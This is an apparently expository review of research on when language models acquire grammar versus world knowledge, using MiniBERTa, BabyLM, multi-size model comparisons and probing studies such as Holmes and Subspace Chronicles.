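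| Filler-gap dependencies | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

"When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?" places nearly all of the improvement in agreement between 1 million and 10 million words. This holds for determiner-noun agreement ("these cats", not "this cats"), but on subject-verb agreement the models gained 24 points over that range and another 14 beyond 10 million words.

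Filler-gap dependencies and island effects both involve wh-words. In "What did Ann buy?", the word "what" fills the gap after "buy". An island is a part of a sentence that cannot contain such a gap, which is why "What did Ann buy bread and?" is ungrammatical. The paper describes these phenomena as slower to learn, with 90% of the possible improvement occurring between 1 million and 100 million words. It suggests that learning is slow because the related words are far apart and such sentences are rare.

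But the raw scores in the paper's appendix do not support the 90% figure. On island effects, about 60% of the gain over the 1-million-word models came after 100 million words, and the largest step was the 14 points between 1 billion and 30 billion. On filler-gap dependencies, nearly half of the gain came after 100 million. The models were still improving on both phenomena at the corpus sizes where the benchmark scores rose, so the average overstates how much earlier they learn grammar than understanding.

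The quantifier score also hardly changes, but for a different reason, which is that no model learned to handle these contrasts well. One pair contrasts "Nobody ate more than two cookies" with the unacceptable "Nobody ate at least two cookies". The authors suspect that such contrasts depend on pragmatic knowledge, which concerns how people use sentences in context. A score can therefore be flat because the model has learned either nearly everything the test measures or very little of it.

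Two earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite also found that models learn agreement from relatively little text. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) found large improvements in subject-verb agreement and reflexive pronouns up to 10 million words, and little between 10 million and 80 million. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) found that a GPT-2 model trained on 42 million words did roughly as well on a syntax benchmark as a similar model trained on 100 times as much text.

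### The scores that rose late

Unlike scores on the other probing tasks, scores on Winograd sentences rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues inferred that common sense takes more text to learn than grammar. In 2021, they added that the Winograd dataset is smaller than the others and that results on such tasks depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. The scores are also noisy, and the codelength probes probably failed to learn the task.

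LAMA gives better evidence of knowledge acquired late, since it trains no classifier. Most of its curves climb fastest after 100 million words, and many show no clear sign of levelling off by 30 billion. On the everyday facts in ConceptNet, the share of blanks that the model filled with exactly the right word rose by more than 5 percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words. That is a large gain, given that even RoBERTa-base got fewer than one in five right.

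The five SuperGLUE tasks are these:

- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- CommitmentBank (CB) asks whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause.
- COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event.
- WiC asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.
- RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.

On most of the tasks, the fitted curve rises fastest beyond 1 billion words. Only CommitmentBank may have levelled off by 30 billion. The authors expect substantial further gains from 10 to 100 times more text.

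Zhang and colleagues chose five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks because they expected scores on them to vary at these corpus sizes, so the average may exaggerate how much SuperGLUE as a whole depends on scale. A curve that is still rising at its last point also gives little information about *P*∞. That last point comes from a single model, which they counted several times to give every corpus size equal weight.

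WiC also fits the conclusion poorly. Telling apart two senses of a word is a linguistic skill by most definitions, yet WiC's curve shows no more sign of levelling off than BoolQ's. Similarly, when choosing features for their own study, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues dropped a task about recognising sentences that contain antonyms, because only RoBERTa-base could learn it, even from unambiguous labels. Models therefore learn some aspects of word meaning late too, and a set of probes that leaves out the features small models cannot learn will show early saturation partly because of that choice.

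### What the authors concluded

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on 100 million words already encodes a large share of the tested features and can still do badly on SuperGLUE, so those features probably don't drive the later improvement, although a model almost certainly needs them. They first called for looking beyond "probing for linguistic features". In 2021 they changed this to "core linguistic knowledge" and revised the abstract to call the other forms of knowledge "unidentified".

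The paper offers two possible explanations. One is that smaller models lack knowledge of the world. People learn much of their common sense from experience outside language, so a model that has only text should need far more text than a person does. The Winograd and LAMA curves fit this explanation, but not completely. Gains on LAMA show signs of slowing between 1 billion and 30 billion words while gains on SuperGLUE do not, so the kind of facts LAMA tests cannot account for all of SuperGLUE's late gain.

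The other explanation is that a model encodes linguistic features before it can use them on a task. It draws on Warstadt and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa needs billions of words before it prefers linguistic features to superficial ones in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues expected that, if this explanation were right, codelength would improve later than accuracy, but it did not. They do not rule the explanation out, because total codelength mostly followed the fully trained probe's error and may not have isolated how accessible the features were.

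If the models lack facts, linguistic probes are measuring the wrong knowledge. If the models fail to use features they already encode, the late improvement is still about language, but the probes don't measure how the models use those features. The study doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

### What else differed between the models

The models come in two sizes. The three trained on 1 million words have 45 million parameters in six layers, because Warstadt and colleagues found that smaller models predicted better with so little text. All the others, including the untrained baselines, have 125 million parameters in twelve layers. Many of the curves are steepest between 1 million and 10 million words, where the amount of text grows tenfold and the number of parameters nearly triples. Model size is constant from 10 million words upward, so it cannot explain either the plateau or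 the late gains.

RoBERTa-base, at the top of the range, was also trained on more varied text than the MiniBERTas. The MiniBERTas learned from Wikipedia and self-published books from Smashwords, in a ratio of about 3 to 1, while RoBERTa-base also had news, web pages and stories. The Winograd score improves, and most of the SuperGLUE gains occur, at the same step as this change in text. Liu and colleagues had found that a mixed corpus produced better models than Wikipedia alone, so some of the late improvement may come from the more varied text.

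BERT-base was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books. It scored 84.2% on BLiMP, 2.4 points above the average of the billion-word MiniBERTas and 1.2 below RoBERTa-base. On island effects it scored 73.6%, about midway between the two. Training on more than a billion words of the same kind of text evidently can improve grammar, though BERT's training procedure also differed.

Models given more text were also trained for longer. The model card, nyu-mll's *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*, lists the maximum number of updates and the number of text sequences per update. Multiplying them gives at most 5 million sequences for the best 10-million-word model and 127 million for the best billion-word model, about 25 times as many. A run could end sooner if predictions on held-out text stopped improving.

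Prediction also levelled off early. *The MiniBERTas* reports best perplexities of 134.18, 10.78, 4.61 and 3.84 at the four corpus sizes, and 3.41 for RoBERTa-base. In bits per predicted token, the successive improvements are 3.6, 1.2, 0.26 and 0.17. The last and smallest improvement covers the range over which most SuperGLUE scores rose fastest. So a measure that isn't specifically about grammar can also change very little while benchmark scores rise, and a criticism of probing on these grounds would also apply to the model's training objective.

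### The number of labelled examples

A shortage of labeled examples could by itself make a fine-tuning score rise late, even if models pretrained on less text already had the relevant knowledge. With only a few hundred examples, a model may need excellent vectors to learn the task, while a model with poorer vectors could learn it from a few thousand.

The datasets vary widely in size. The part-of-speech task has about 2 million labelled training words. The task of classifying relations between nouns has about 7,000 examples, and the Winograd task has fewer than 2,000. In SuperGLUE, BoolQ has about 9,400 training examples, WiC more than 5,000, RTE about 2,500, COPA 400 and CommitmentBank 250.

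The number of labels probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. If scarce labels were the main cause of the delay, CommitmentBank should have been among the last to level off and BoolQ among the first, but CommitmentBank is the only one that may have levelled off. The noun-relation probe also levelled off at around 100 million words, with about as many labels as WiC has. Scarce labels could still explain the Winograd curve, since that dataset is the smallest of the ten used for probing.

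A direct test would be to cut every probe's training set to a few hundred examples and see whether the curves rise later. Codelength partly captures this effect because it includes the errors a probe makes after seeing few labels, but those errors contribute little to the total. Even with equal numbers of labels, fine-tuning would differ from probing because it changes the whole model, not just a classifier on top of frozen vectors.

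### T5 and repeated text

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues got a conflicting result in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They trained T5, a text-to-text model, on truncated copies of a large web corpus. Every version processed about 34 billion tokens, so the versions with less text repeated it more often. With only about 500 million distinct tokens, repeated some 64 times, T5 did about as well on SuperGLUE and other tasks as with 34 billion, although the MiniBERTas' curves suggest that this would be far too little text. Performance got worse only with still smaller corpora.

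Zhang and colleagues replied in 2020 that T5 had a different architecture and training, and that the MiniBERTas were trained with early stopping instead of for a fixed number of updates. They conceded that, within limits, the number of distinct tokens might matter less than the number of updates. The 2021 version leaves out this concession and adds that T5 has roughly twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-base and that each of its inputs begins with a short text naming the task.

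The concession seems right, since the MiniBERTas trained on less text also received less training. Some of the apparent effect of corpus size on SuperGLUE may therefore come from longer training.

The T5 result comes from a baseline that, by Raffel and colleagues' estimate, processed only a sixty-fourth as much text as RoBERTa. At RoBERTa's length of training, a corpus of 500 million tokens would repeat more than 4,000 times, and they avoided heavy repetition in their final models because they had found that it could be harmful. Training four times longer on fresh text raised T5's SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 74.7. The experiment weakens the claim that understanding requires billions of *different* words, but it doesn't show the order in which models learn grammar and understanding, because they did not test grammar separately.

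In *On the Importance of Pre-training Data Volume for Compact Language Models*, Micheli, d'Hoffschmidt and Fleuret (2020) found a similar pattern in French. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study's model trained on 100 MB of text answered questions about as well as those trained on up to 4 GB.

### Grammar from 10 million to 100 million words in later work

Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, tested the same twelve MiniBERTas with a more demanding probe, called a structural probe. This is a linear transformation of the word vectors, trained so that the distance between two words matches their distance in the sentence's syntax tree. The main score is the percentage of the tree's links that the probe recovers.

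Averaged over the three models of each size, this score was 56.2% at 1 million words, 61.2% at 10 million, 69.3% at 100 million and 73.6% at 1 billion. The largest gain came between 10 million and 100 million words, where scores on the ordinary syntactic probes had nearly leveled off. The early plateau therefore depends partly on having the probe predict single labels instead of whole trees. Training settings also affected the score. Two of the billion-word models differed by 6.5 points, more than the average gain from the last tenfold increase in text, although their perplexities were close, at 3.93 and 3.84.

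The same study also used SyntaxGym, a collection of tests that check whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical continuations of a sentence. More training text did not always improve the scores. One of the models trained on 100 million words beat all three of those trained on a billion, and two models trained on the same 100 million words differed by 15 points. On three of the six groups of tests, models with less pretraining did as well as or better than those with more. Scores vary so much within one corpus size that three models are too few to locate a plateau precisely.

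Since 2023, teams in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train language models on corpora in this size range. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set up two tracks with fixed corpora of 10 million and 100 million words, and a third that limited only the amount of text. The limits reflect how much language children hear. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), a competing team's paper, cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. The corpora also reflect the kind of language children hear, with a high proportion of transcribed speech.

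The organisers scored the models on BLiMP, SuperGLUE and the test of feature preferences from *Learning Which Features Matter*. These scores are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' because the organisers removed every test item containing a word that appears at most once in the 10-million-word corpus. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) describes this filtering. It makes the tests easier for small models, which would otherwise score lower on items with words that were rare or absent in their training data.

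*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners, among more than 30 submissions to the first round, used an architecture called LTG-BERT and outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Other teams did well by training on shorter sequences of text or by training a small model to imitate a larger one. The amounts of text that Zhang and colleagues estimated are therefore specific to RoBERTa and its training procedure. Because the evaluation included SuperGLUE, the result also casts some doubt on the idea that good scores on such tasks always take billions of words. It doesn't show that 100 million words are enough for language understanding in general, and the organisers note that language models still do worse than people on many evaluations despite having far more text.

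In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe a competition that kept the 10-million-word and 100-million-word tracks, improved the corpora and added a track that combined text with images. They concluded that there was still significant room for innovation at this scale, especially in models that learn from both text and images. Chang and Bergen's summary of the wider literature on text-only models fits the BLiMP table. They report that models learn syntax early and fairly robustly, and that their predictions still become more grammatical as the corpus and the model grow.

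## Grammar and factual knowledge in models from 135 million to 32 billion parameters

The MiniBERTas differ mainly in how much text they learned from. Developers also make models more capable by adding parameters, so grammar scores might level off as parameter counts grow too. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) compared 23 open models from seven families, with 135 million to 32.8 billion parameters. They hope to build small models that handle language well and look up facts elsewhere, which would work only if language skills need fewer parameters than memorised facts do.

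### Three composite scores

The researchers tested each model with standard benchmarks rather than probes. They did no fine-tuning, gave no worked examples, and averaged the results into three scores.

- **Linguistic competence** is the mean of BLiMP, the word-sense test WiC, and a "semantic" score. The semantic score averages two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI) and one of whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).
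- **External factual knowledge** covers tasks that supply a passage or a premise, including BoolQ, COPA, ReCoRD and LAMBADA, in which the model guesses the last word of a story.
- **Internal factual knowledge** covers what the model has memorised. It combines TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions asked without supporting documents, with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

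Other researchers would group these tests differently. WiC and RTE count towards linguistic competence here, but Zhang and colleagues used them to measure the language understanding that comes later than grammar. COPA counts as a factual test, although it is about cause and effect.

### What the regression slopes mean

Collado-Montañez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each composite score, using the logarithm of the number of parameters *N*:

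$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log N$$

The slope *b* was 0.029 for linguistic competence and 0.059 for internal factual knowledge. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but refitting the line to its published scores reproduces both slopes with the natural logarithm. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore adds *b* × ln 10 to the score, which is about 7 percentage points for linguistic competence and 14 for internal factual knowledge. If the logarithm were base 10, the gains would be only about 3 and 6 points.

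Model size accounts for about 81% of the variation between models in memorised facts (R² = 0.81) and about 50% of the variation in linguistic competence.

A line of this kind cannot show saturation, because it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in model size. To support the paper's claim of diminishing returns beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers instead sorted the models into the smallest quarter, the middle half and the largest quarter, and tested whether scores in one group tended to rank above those in another.

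The results don't establish that linguistic competence and memorised facts improve differently with model size. Neither gain between the middle and largest groups was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.062 for linguistic competence and 0.078 for memorised facts). Between the smallest and middle groups, only the gain in memorised facts was significant. If anything, this suggests that linguistic competence improves later. The smallest and largest groups contain only about six models each, so the tests could easily miss a real difference.

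### BLiMP stays flat while the rest of the composite rises

Fitting the same kind of line to each component of the linguistic score makes the results clearer. The table shows the gains for the components and composites, calculated from the published scores.

| Score | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.0 |
| WiC | 5.2 |
| Entailment and paraphrase (RTE, MNLI, QQP) | 14.9 |
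| Linguistic competence | 6.7 |
| External factual knowledge | 6.5 |
| Internal factual knowledge | 13.6 |

Entailment and paraphrase scores rise slightly faster than scores on memorised facts, while BLiMP scores do not rise at all. The moderate slope for linguistic competence comes from averaging entailment, paraphrase and BLiMP with WiC, and it describes none of them well. External factual knowledge also rises no faster than linguistic competence. The comparison therefore shows a contrast between BLiMP and nearly everything else, but it gives little support for the general claim that small models have language and lack knowledge.

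The same contrast appears within Qwen2.5, which has more sizes in the comparison than any other family. All scores are percentages.

| Parameters | BLiMP | WiC | Entailment and paraphrase | Internal factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 81.8 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 20.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | 72.7 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 39.9 |
| 7 billion | 82.3 | 58.2 | 76.8 | 38.0 |
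| 14 billion | 83.2 | 51.9 | 78.0 | 45.4 |
| 32 billion | 82.9 | 67.1 | 80.7 | 42.9 |

From the smallest model to the largest, BLiMP gains 1 point, entailment and paraphrase 25, and memorised facts 23.

Part of the rise in entailment and paraphrase scores probably comes from a better ability to answer questions in the required format. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model in the study, scored 49.5% on RTE, which has two possible answers, and 34.0% on MNLI, which has three. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so they don't show whether the model knew anything relevant. On QQP, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41%, well below the 68% of the smallest Qwen2.5. Llama has 16 times as many parameters, so the gap is more likely due to trouble with the question format than to a weaker ability to recognise paraphrases. BLiMP avoids the problem because the model only has to assign probabilities to sentences.

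Different starting scores also affect the comparison, as they did with LAMA. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on BLiMP and WiC but close to zero on open-ended trivia questions, so scores for memorised facts appear to rise more steeply in percentage points.

### A plateau below the ceiling

Eighteen of the 23 models score between 79.1% and 83.2% on BLiMP. The other five (the two Yi-1.5 models, the two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-3B) score between 69.4% and 78.0%. Yi-1.5-9B scores almost nine points below SmolLM2-135M, despite having about 65 times as many parameters. Its English is surely not that much worse, so the low scores seem more likely to come from a mismatch between these models and the test software. Without those five models, BLiMP accuracy rises by only about 0.8 points per tenfold increase in size, or roughly 2 points over the whole range.

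The models still have room to improve. All 23 score below both human raters (88.6%) and the much older and smaller RoBERTa-base (85.4%). The comparison with RoBERTa is loose because RoBERTa can use the text on both sides of a word, while these models can use only the text before it.

Collado-Montañez and colleagues report only the overall BLiMP average, so their results don't show which errors remain. The MiniBERTa results for quantifiers, which stayed low at every corpus size, suggest that larger models may still fail on the same few phenomena. Alternatively, gains on some phenomena may cancel losses on others. Larger models would be learning new grammar only in the second case.

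The small models are small only in parameter count, since even the smallest Qwen2.5 was trained on hundreds of times as much text as RoBERTa. The flat BLiMP scores suggest that half a billion parameters are enough for this level of grammar when a model is trained on that much text, but they don't show that a small model could learn as much from a small corpus.

Differences between model families are also large. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 62.1% on linguistic competence, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B (62.3%) and higher than Gemma 2 9B (60.6%). On memorised facts, the largest OLMo 2 model scores 57.8%, compared with 42.9% for the Qwen2.5 model of almost the same size. Training text and methods can matter as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

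### Probes on 59 models

The information a probe can extract could still change while the BLiMP score stays flat. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on the final layer of 59 models. Its benchmark has 208 datasets covering 66 phenomena in five areas: morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning (such as detecting negation) and discourse (such as how two passages relate).

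They found that linguistic competence increases with size, particularly in morphology and syntax. To examine the effect of size more closely, they compared thirteen models from the Pythia and T5 families. The result differed by area:

- Morphology and syntax started low and jumped once Pythia passed 0.5 billion parameters and T5 passed 1 billion. After that, they grew slowly but steadily.
- Semantics, reasoning and discourse started higher and improved continuously.

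A jump followed by slow growth resembles the learning curves for grammar over training, but the measure here is a *mean winning rate*, which is how often a model beats the others in the benchmark. It ranged from about 20% to 60% across the Pythia models and from 40% to 70% across the T5 models. Because a winning rate depends on rank, it can rise sharply when accuracy hardly changes. Suppose ten of the 59 models score between 94.0% and 94.9% on some dataset. A model that improves from 93.9% to 95.0% overtakes all ten, and its winning rate on that dataset rises by 17 points. The steady increase in Waldis and colleagues' rankings is therefore compatible with accuracy that has nearly levelled off.

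Larger models may also have an advantage unrelated to grammar, because their vectors are usually longer and give a linear probe more weights to fit the labels. Control tasks could show how much this matters, but Waldis and colleagues ran them only on models with 10 million to 200 million parameters, to save computing time. The average selectivity was 0.31, which supports the probe results for small models but is little evidence about the gains at larger sizes.

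In Blevins and colleagues' multilingual model, grammar became easier to extract from lower layers during training. If the same happens as models grow, final-layer probes will underestimate the larger models' grammatical knowledge, which would offset some of the advantage of longer vectors.

#### Reading in both directions

In some of the tests, whether a model was an encoder or a decoder mattered more than its size. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa compute a word's vector from the text before and after it, while decoders such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 use only the text before it. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the encoders had a mean winning rate of 52% and the decoders 21%. Waldis and colleagues also probed the parts of speech of the 20 most common words. Larger decoders did better and more consistently, but even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match the small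 encoders.

This does not necessarily mean that Llama 2 has learned less grammar. When "love" begins a sentence, a decoder's vector for that word cannot reflect whether the next word is "it" or "conquers", even though the next word may determine whether "love" is a verb or a noun. The decoder can use the next word in later vectors, but the probe is given only the vector for "love". Larger decoders may score higher partly because they better predict what comes next.

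Instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow written requests, can also change the scores without changing the model's size. On average, it raised winning rates by 10% in morphology and 5% in syntax but lowered them by 3% in semantics. It raised the morphology rate of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, by 41%. Many open models come in both tuned and untuned versions, so a comparison that mixes them can confuse the effect of tuning with that of size.

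#### Agreement with other benchmarks

Waldis and colleagues compared their rankings of models by probe score with those of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on tasks such as mathematics and general knowledge. The correlation was 0.78 for reasoning probes, 0.65 for morphology and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the other areas, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Probe scores therefore help predict which models perform better on harder tasks. But larger models tend to do better on both the probes and these tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that a better grasp of morphology contributes to better performance in mathematics.

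They also compared probe rankings on BLiMP tasks with rankings from HELM, a benchmark that presents such questions to models through written instructions. The correlation was only 0.05, and most of the HELM results were worse than random guessing. This supports the suspicion that question formats distort the entailment and paraphrase scores in the 23-model comparison. Two studies presented as tests of grammar can also produce almost unrelated rankings of the same models.

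### Three sizes of Qwen2.5 under the probe

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute probing scores for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about how well language models predict human brain activity. Its probing results come from FlashHolmes, a shortened version of Holmes that trains each probe on 1/32 of the examples.

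The table shows seven of the 14 tasks for which they list scores in the full-precision models.

| Task | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement of reflexives ("themselves", not "itself") | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gender agreement of reflexives ("herself", not "himself") | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Adjunct islands | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Number of the object | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
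| Animacy of the object | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Coreference | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Classifying spans for negation | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

An adjunct island is an island formed by a clause such as "before Bob left". Coreference is when two or more expressions refer to the same thing.

Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, seven of the 14 scores reported by Oota and colleagues rise, six fall and one stays the same, which doesn't support their claim that syntax and semantics improve steadily with scale. An average over such changes could look flat while the individual scores move by 20 or 30 points, and the same could be true of BLiMP's overall average.

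The 7-billion-parameter model's lower animacy score is not enough, though, to show that it encodes animacy less well. Each result is a single score from a probe trained on few examples, and such probes overfit more easily when the vectors are longer. Some of the results are also strangely unstable. Storing the 3-billion-parameter model's weights at lower precision with a method called GPTQ reduced its score on one discourse task from 0.80 to 0.41, while two other methods left it nearly unchanged. Distinguishing real changes in grammar from noise would require repeated runs and a comparison of several layers.

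### Where small models fall short

Studies of smaller networks had already suggested that parameter count was not the main influence on grammar. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model type and corpus size on 34 sets of syntactic tests. According to Pérez-Mayos and colleagues, that study concluded that architecture mattered more than the amount of training text. Chang and Bergen report that, across model sizes, models that predict text better tend to be better at syntax, but that this relationship is unclear among models of the same size. They also note that larger models need more text to train efficiently, so they may do better at syntax partly because of the larger corpus.

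The effects of model size and training data are hard to separate in the MiniBERTas, because the models trained on 1 million words also have fewer parameters than the rest. After fine-tuning, these models scored 65.5% at dependency parsing, which means identifying the grammatical links between words in a sentence. Those trained on 10 million words scored 79.9%, a gain of more than 14 points, while the next tenfold increase in text added only 4. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues cannot say how much of the first gain came from the additional parameters.

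They also found a weakness that short test sentences can hide. Five of their test sets have a second version with extra words between the parts of the sentence that depend on each other. In "The girl who had three dogs plays", for instance, the verb has to agree with "girl", although "dogs" is closer. Every MiniBERTa did worse on the longer versions, and scores dropped least for the models trained on a billion words. More parameters might also reduce this drop, but neither the BLiMP average nor the Holmes winning rates measure it separately.

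The claim that small models already know grammar therefore holds best for average accuracy on BLiMP's short sentences, in models with at least half a billion parameters and a very large training corpus. It is much less certain for islands, quantifiers and dependencies across intervening clauses. Testing it on these phenomena would require models of several sizes trained on the same text, with raw scores for each phenomenon and control tasks at every size. The claim fails for entailment and paraphrase, if those count as linguistic, because scores on them rise about as fast as scores on memorised facts.

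## What still changes in BERT, OLMo and Pythia after probe accuracy levels off

Researchers train a new probe for every checkpoint, so probe accuracy can stay the same even when the model's vectors change completely. If every vector rotated in the same way between two checkpoints, the second probe would learn rotated weights and score as well as the first. A flat accuracy curve therefore shows only that a classifier can still separate the labels about as well as before. To find out what else changes, researchers have compared the weights of probes from different checkpoints, measured how much noise a probe tolerates, and split the vectors into simpler features.

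### Angles between probes

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) compared probes over the training of five MultiBERTs, public BERT models that differ only in their random starting points, or seeds. Each model was trained for 2 million updates. Many probe scores had nearly reached their final level by the earliest public checkpoint, at 20,000 updates, so the researchers repeated the start of training and saved 29 more checkpoints per seed, nearly all from the first 20,000 updates.

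The linear probes, which cover nine tasks, take a learned mixture of all the layers as input. A probe for a task with *c* labels has *c* lists of 768 weights, one list per label, and a word's vector also has 768 numbers. Together the lists define a subspace, and moving a word's vector at right angles to it changes none of the label scores.

To compare probe *A* with probe *B*, the researchers first replace each probe's weights with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular directions of length one that covers the same subspace. This removes differences that come only from the scale of the weights. They then multiply the two bases, *Q_A* and *Q_B*, and convert the singular values σᵢ of the product into angles:

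$$M = Q_A^{\top} Q_B, \qquad \text{angle}_i = \arccos(\sigma_i)$$

The largest singular value is the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second largest gives the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. An angle of 0° means both probes use the same direction, and 90° means neither direction has a component along the other.

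The probes' scores followed the familiar pattern of leveling off early. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured them in macro-F1, which combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and weights every label equally.

| Task | Course of the probe score |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech; topic of a message | Above 90% of the final score by about 10,000 updates |
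| Semantic tags | Similar, with more variation between seeds |
| Grammatical relations; coreference | Steep rise before 10,000 updates, then a slow climb until about 100,000 |
| Named entities | Still rising after 100,000 |
| Sentiment; whether one sentence follows from another | Early rise, then a small second rise after 100,000 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | Close to guessing for most of training |

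For most tasks, accuracy and codelength came close to 90% of their final values between 10,000 and 100,000 updates, or 0.5% to 5% of training. Probes for parts of speech and coreference scored above 60% even on models with random parameters, so the accuracy figure overstates early progress, as the 97% mark did in the RoBERTa study.

The subspaces kept moving after the scores levelled off. Between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, they shifted by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next, and at the end of training they still shifted by 5° to 20°. However, the early checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, while the public ones are roughly 70,000 apart on average, so the shift per update fell far more than the shift per checkpoint. A small part of the late shift may come from the probes, since two probes trained separately on identical vectors would not have exactly the same weights.

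The angle between two probes can be large even when a model has learned nothing new. Probes for the same task on models with different seeds were more than 80° apart, although the models scored almost equally well. Each model develops its own coordinates from its random starting point, and many arrangements work. Late movement within one model could likewise be drift between equally good arrangements.

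Codelength gives better evidence that some of the late change is an improvement. The code for parts of speech kept getting shorter after accuracy had stopped rising, so a simpler or more confident probe could reach the same accuracy. The codes for coreference, question answering and sentence inference also got shorter, although accuracy on those tasks improved little.

Each task's information also moved between layers. While scores rose steeply, the probes for all the tasks relied on progressively higher layers. Then, until about 500,000 updates, topic information moved to lower layers, sentiment and inference information to higher ones, and grammatical information towards the middle. These shifts would not show up in accuracy, because the probe can give more weight to whichever layer is most useful.

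### Nouns, names and long-range relations

The average score can also level off while scores for some labels are still improving. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues split the part-of-speech score into broad word classes and found that most had stopped improving by about 10,000 updates, but nouns were still improving. Among named entities, scores for times and numbers levelled off early, while scores for persons and organisations in particular kept rising, and those for events and products also improved later.

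The researchers attribute this to the difference between open and closed classes. English has a small, fixed set of determiners and pronouns that recur constantly in training, while new nouns and names keep appearing. But verbs and adjectives are open classes too, and they levelled off with the rest. Names seem a better explanation, because the analysis counts proper names as nouns. Knowing something about the Jordan in question helps in labelling "Jordan" as a person or a country. Linguistic probes may therefore partly measure knowledge of the world, and more so late in training, when the easy labels no longer change.

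Scores for grammatical relations involving whole clauses levelled off later than those for other relations, at around 100,000 updates, and scores for modifiers improved more strongly from that point. Scores for sentiment and inference had their second rise at about the same time. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to connect words over longer distances, which would help with all of these. If they are right, some of the late gains in understanding depend on grammar that is still improving, and a flat grammar score does not mean that the model has finished learning grammar. So far the only evidence is that the curves rise together, and the researchers describe their study as correlational.

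They also fine-tuned the models from five points in training: 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million updates. On most tasks, the model fine-tuned from 20,000 updates reached 90% to 95% of the best performance. For parts of speech, even a model with random parameters could catch up completely, so the labelled data must have been enough to teach the task. Performance on grammatical relations kept improving with pretraining up to the last checkpoint, even though the probe score had levelled off. Question answering became usable only with more than 20,000 updates of pretraining. The linear probe was too simple to solve that task and had stayed close to guessing, so we can infer almost nothing from its flat score about what the model could learn.

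### Lemmas become harder to read

In initial experiments on larger decoders, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probe scores had already levelled off at the earliest available checkpoints. Li and Subramani worked with checkpoints of this kind from two decoders, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They probed for inflection and for the lemma, or dictionary form. The two properties changed in different ways during training:

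- Inflection accuracy was high at the first checkpoint and improved only slightly. Its selectivity rose quickly and then stayed near its final value.
- Lemma accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and fell with further training, while its selectivity gradually rose.

Lemma accuracy did not level off. It fell while selectivity, the gap between lemma accuracy and control-task accuracy, rose, so control-task accuracy must have fallen even further. For example, if lemma accuracy drops from 95% to 80% while selectivity rises from 2 to 12 points, control-task accuracy drops from 93% to 68%.

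The control task depends on recognising the exact word, so this drop means that exact words became harder to recognise from the vectors, which made the lemma probes worse too. Li and Subramani interpret the change as a shift from surface word identity towards representations more useful for prediction. This fits a decoder, whose upper layers have to prepare a prediction of the next word. In the finished Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe recovers the lemma with 98.0% accuracy at the lowest layer and 77.2% at the highest. For inflection, the figures are 94.2% and 95.3%.

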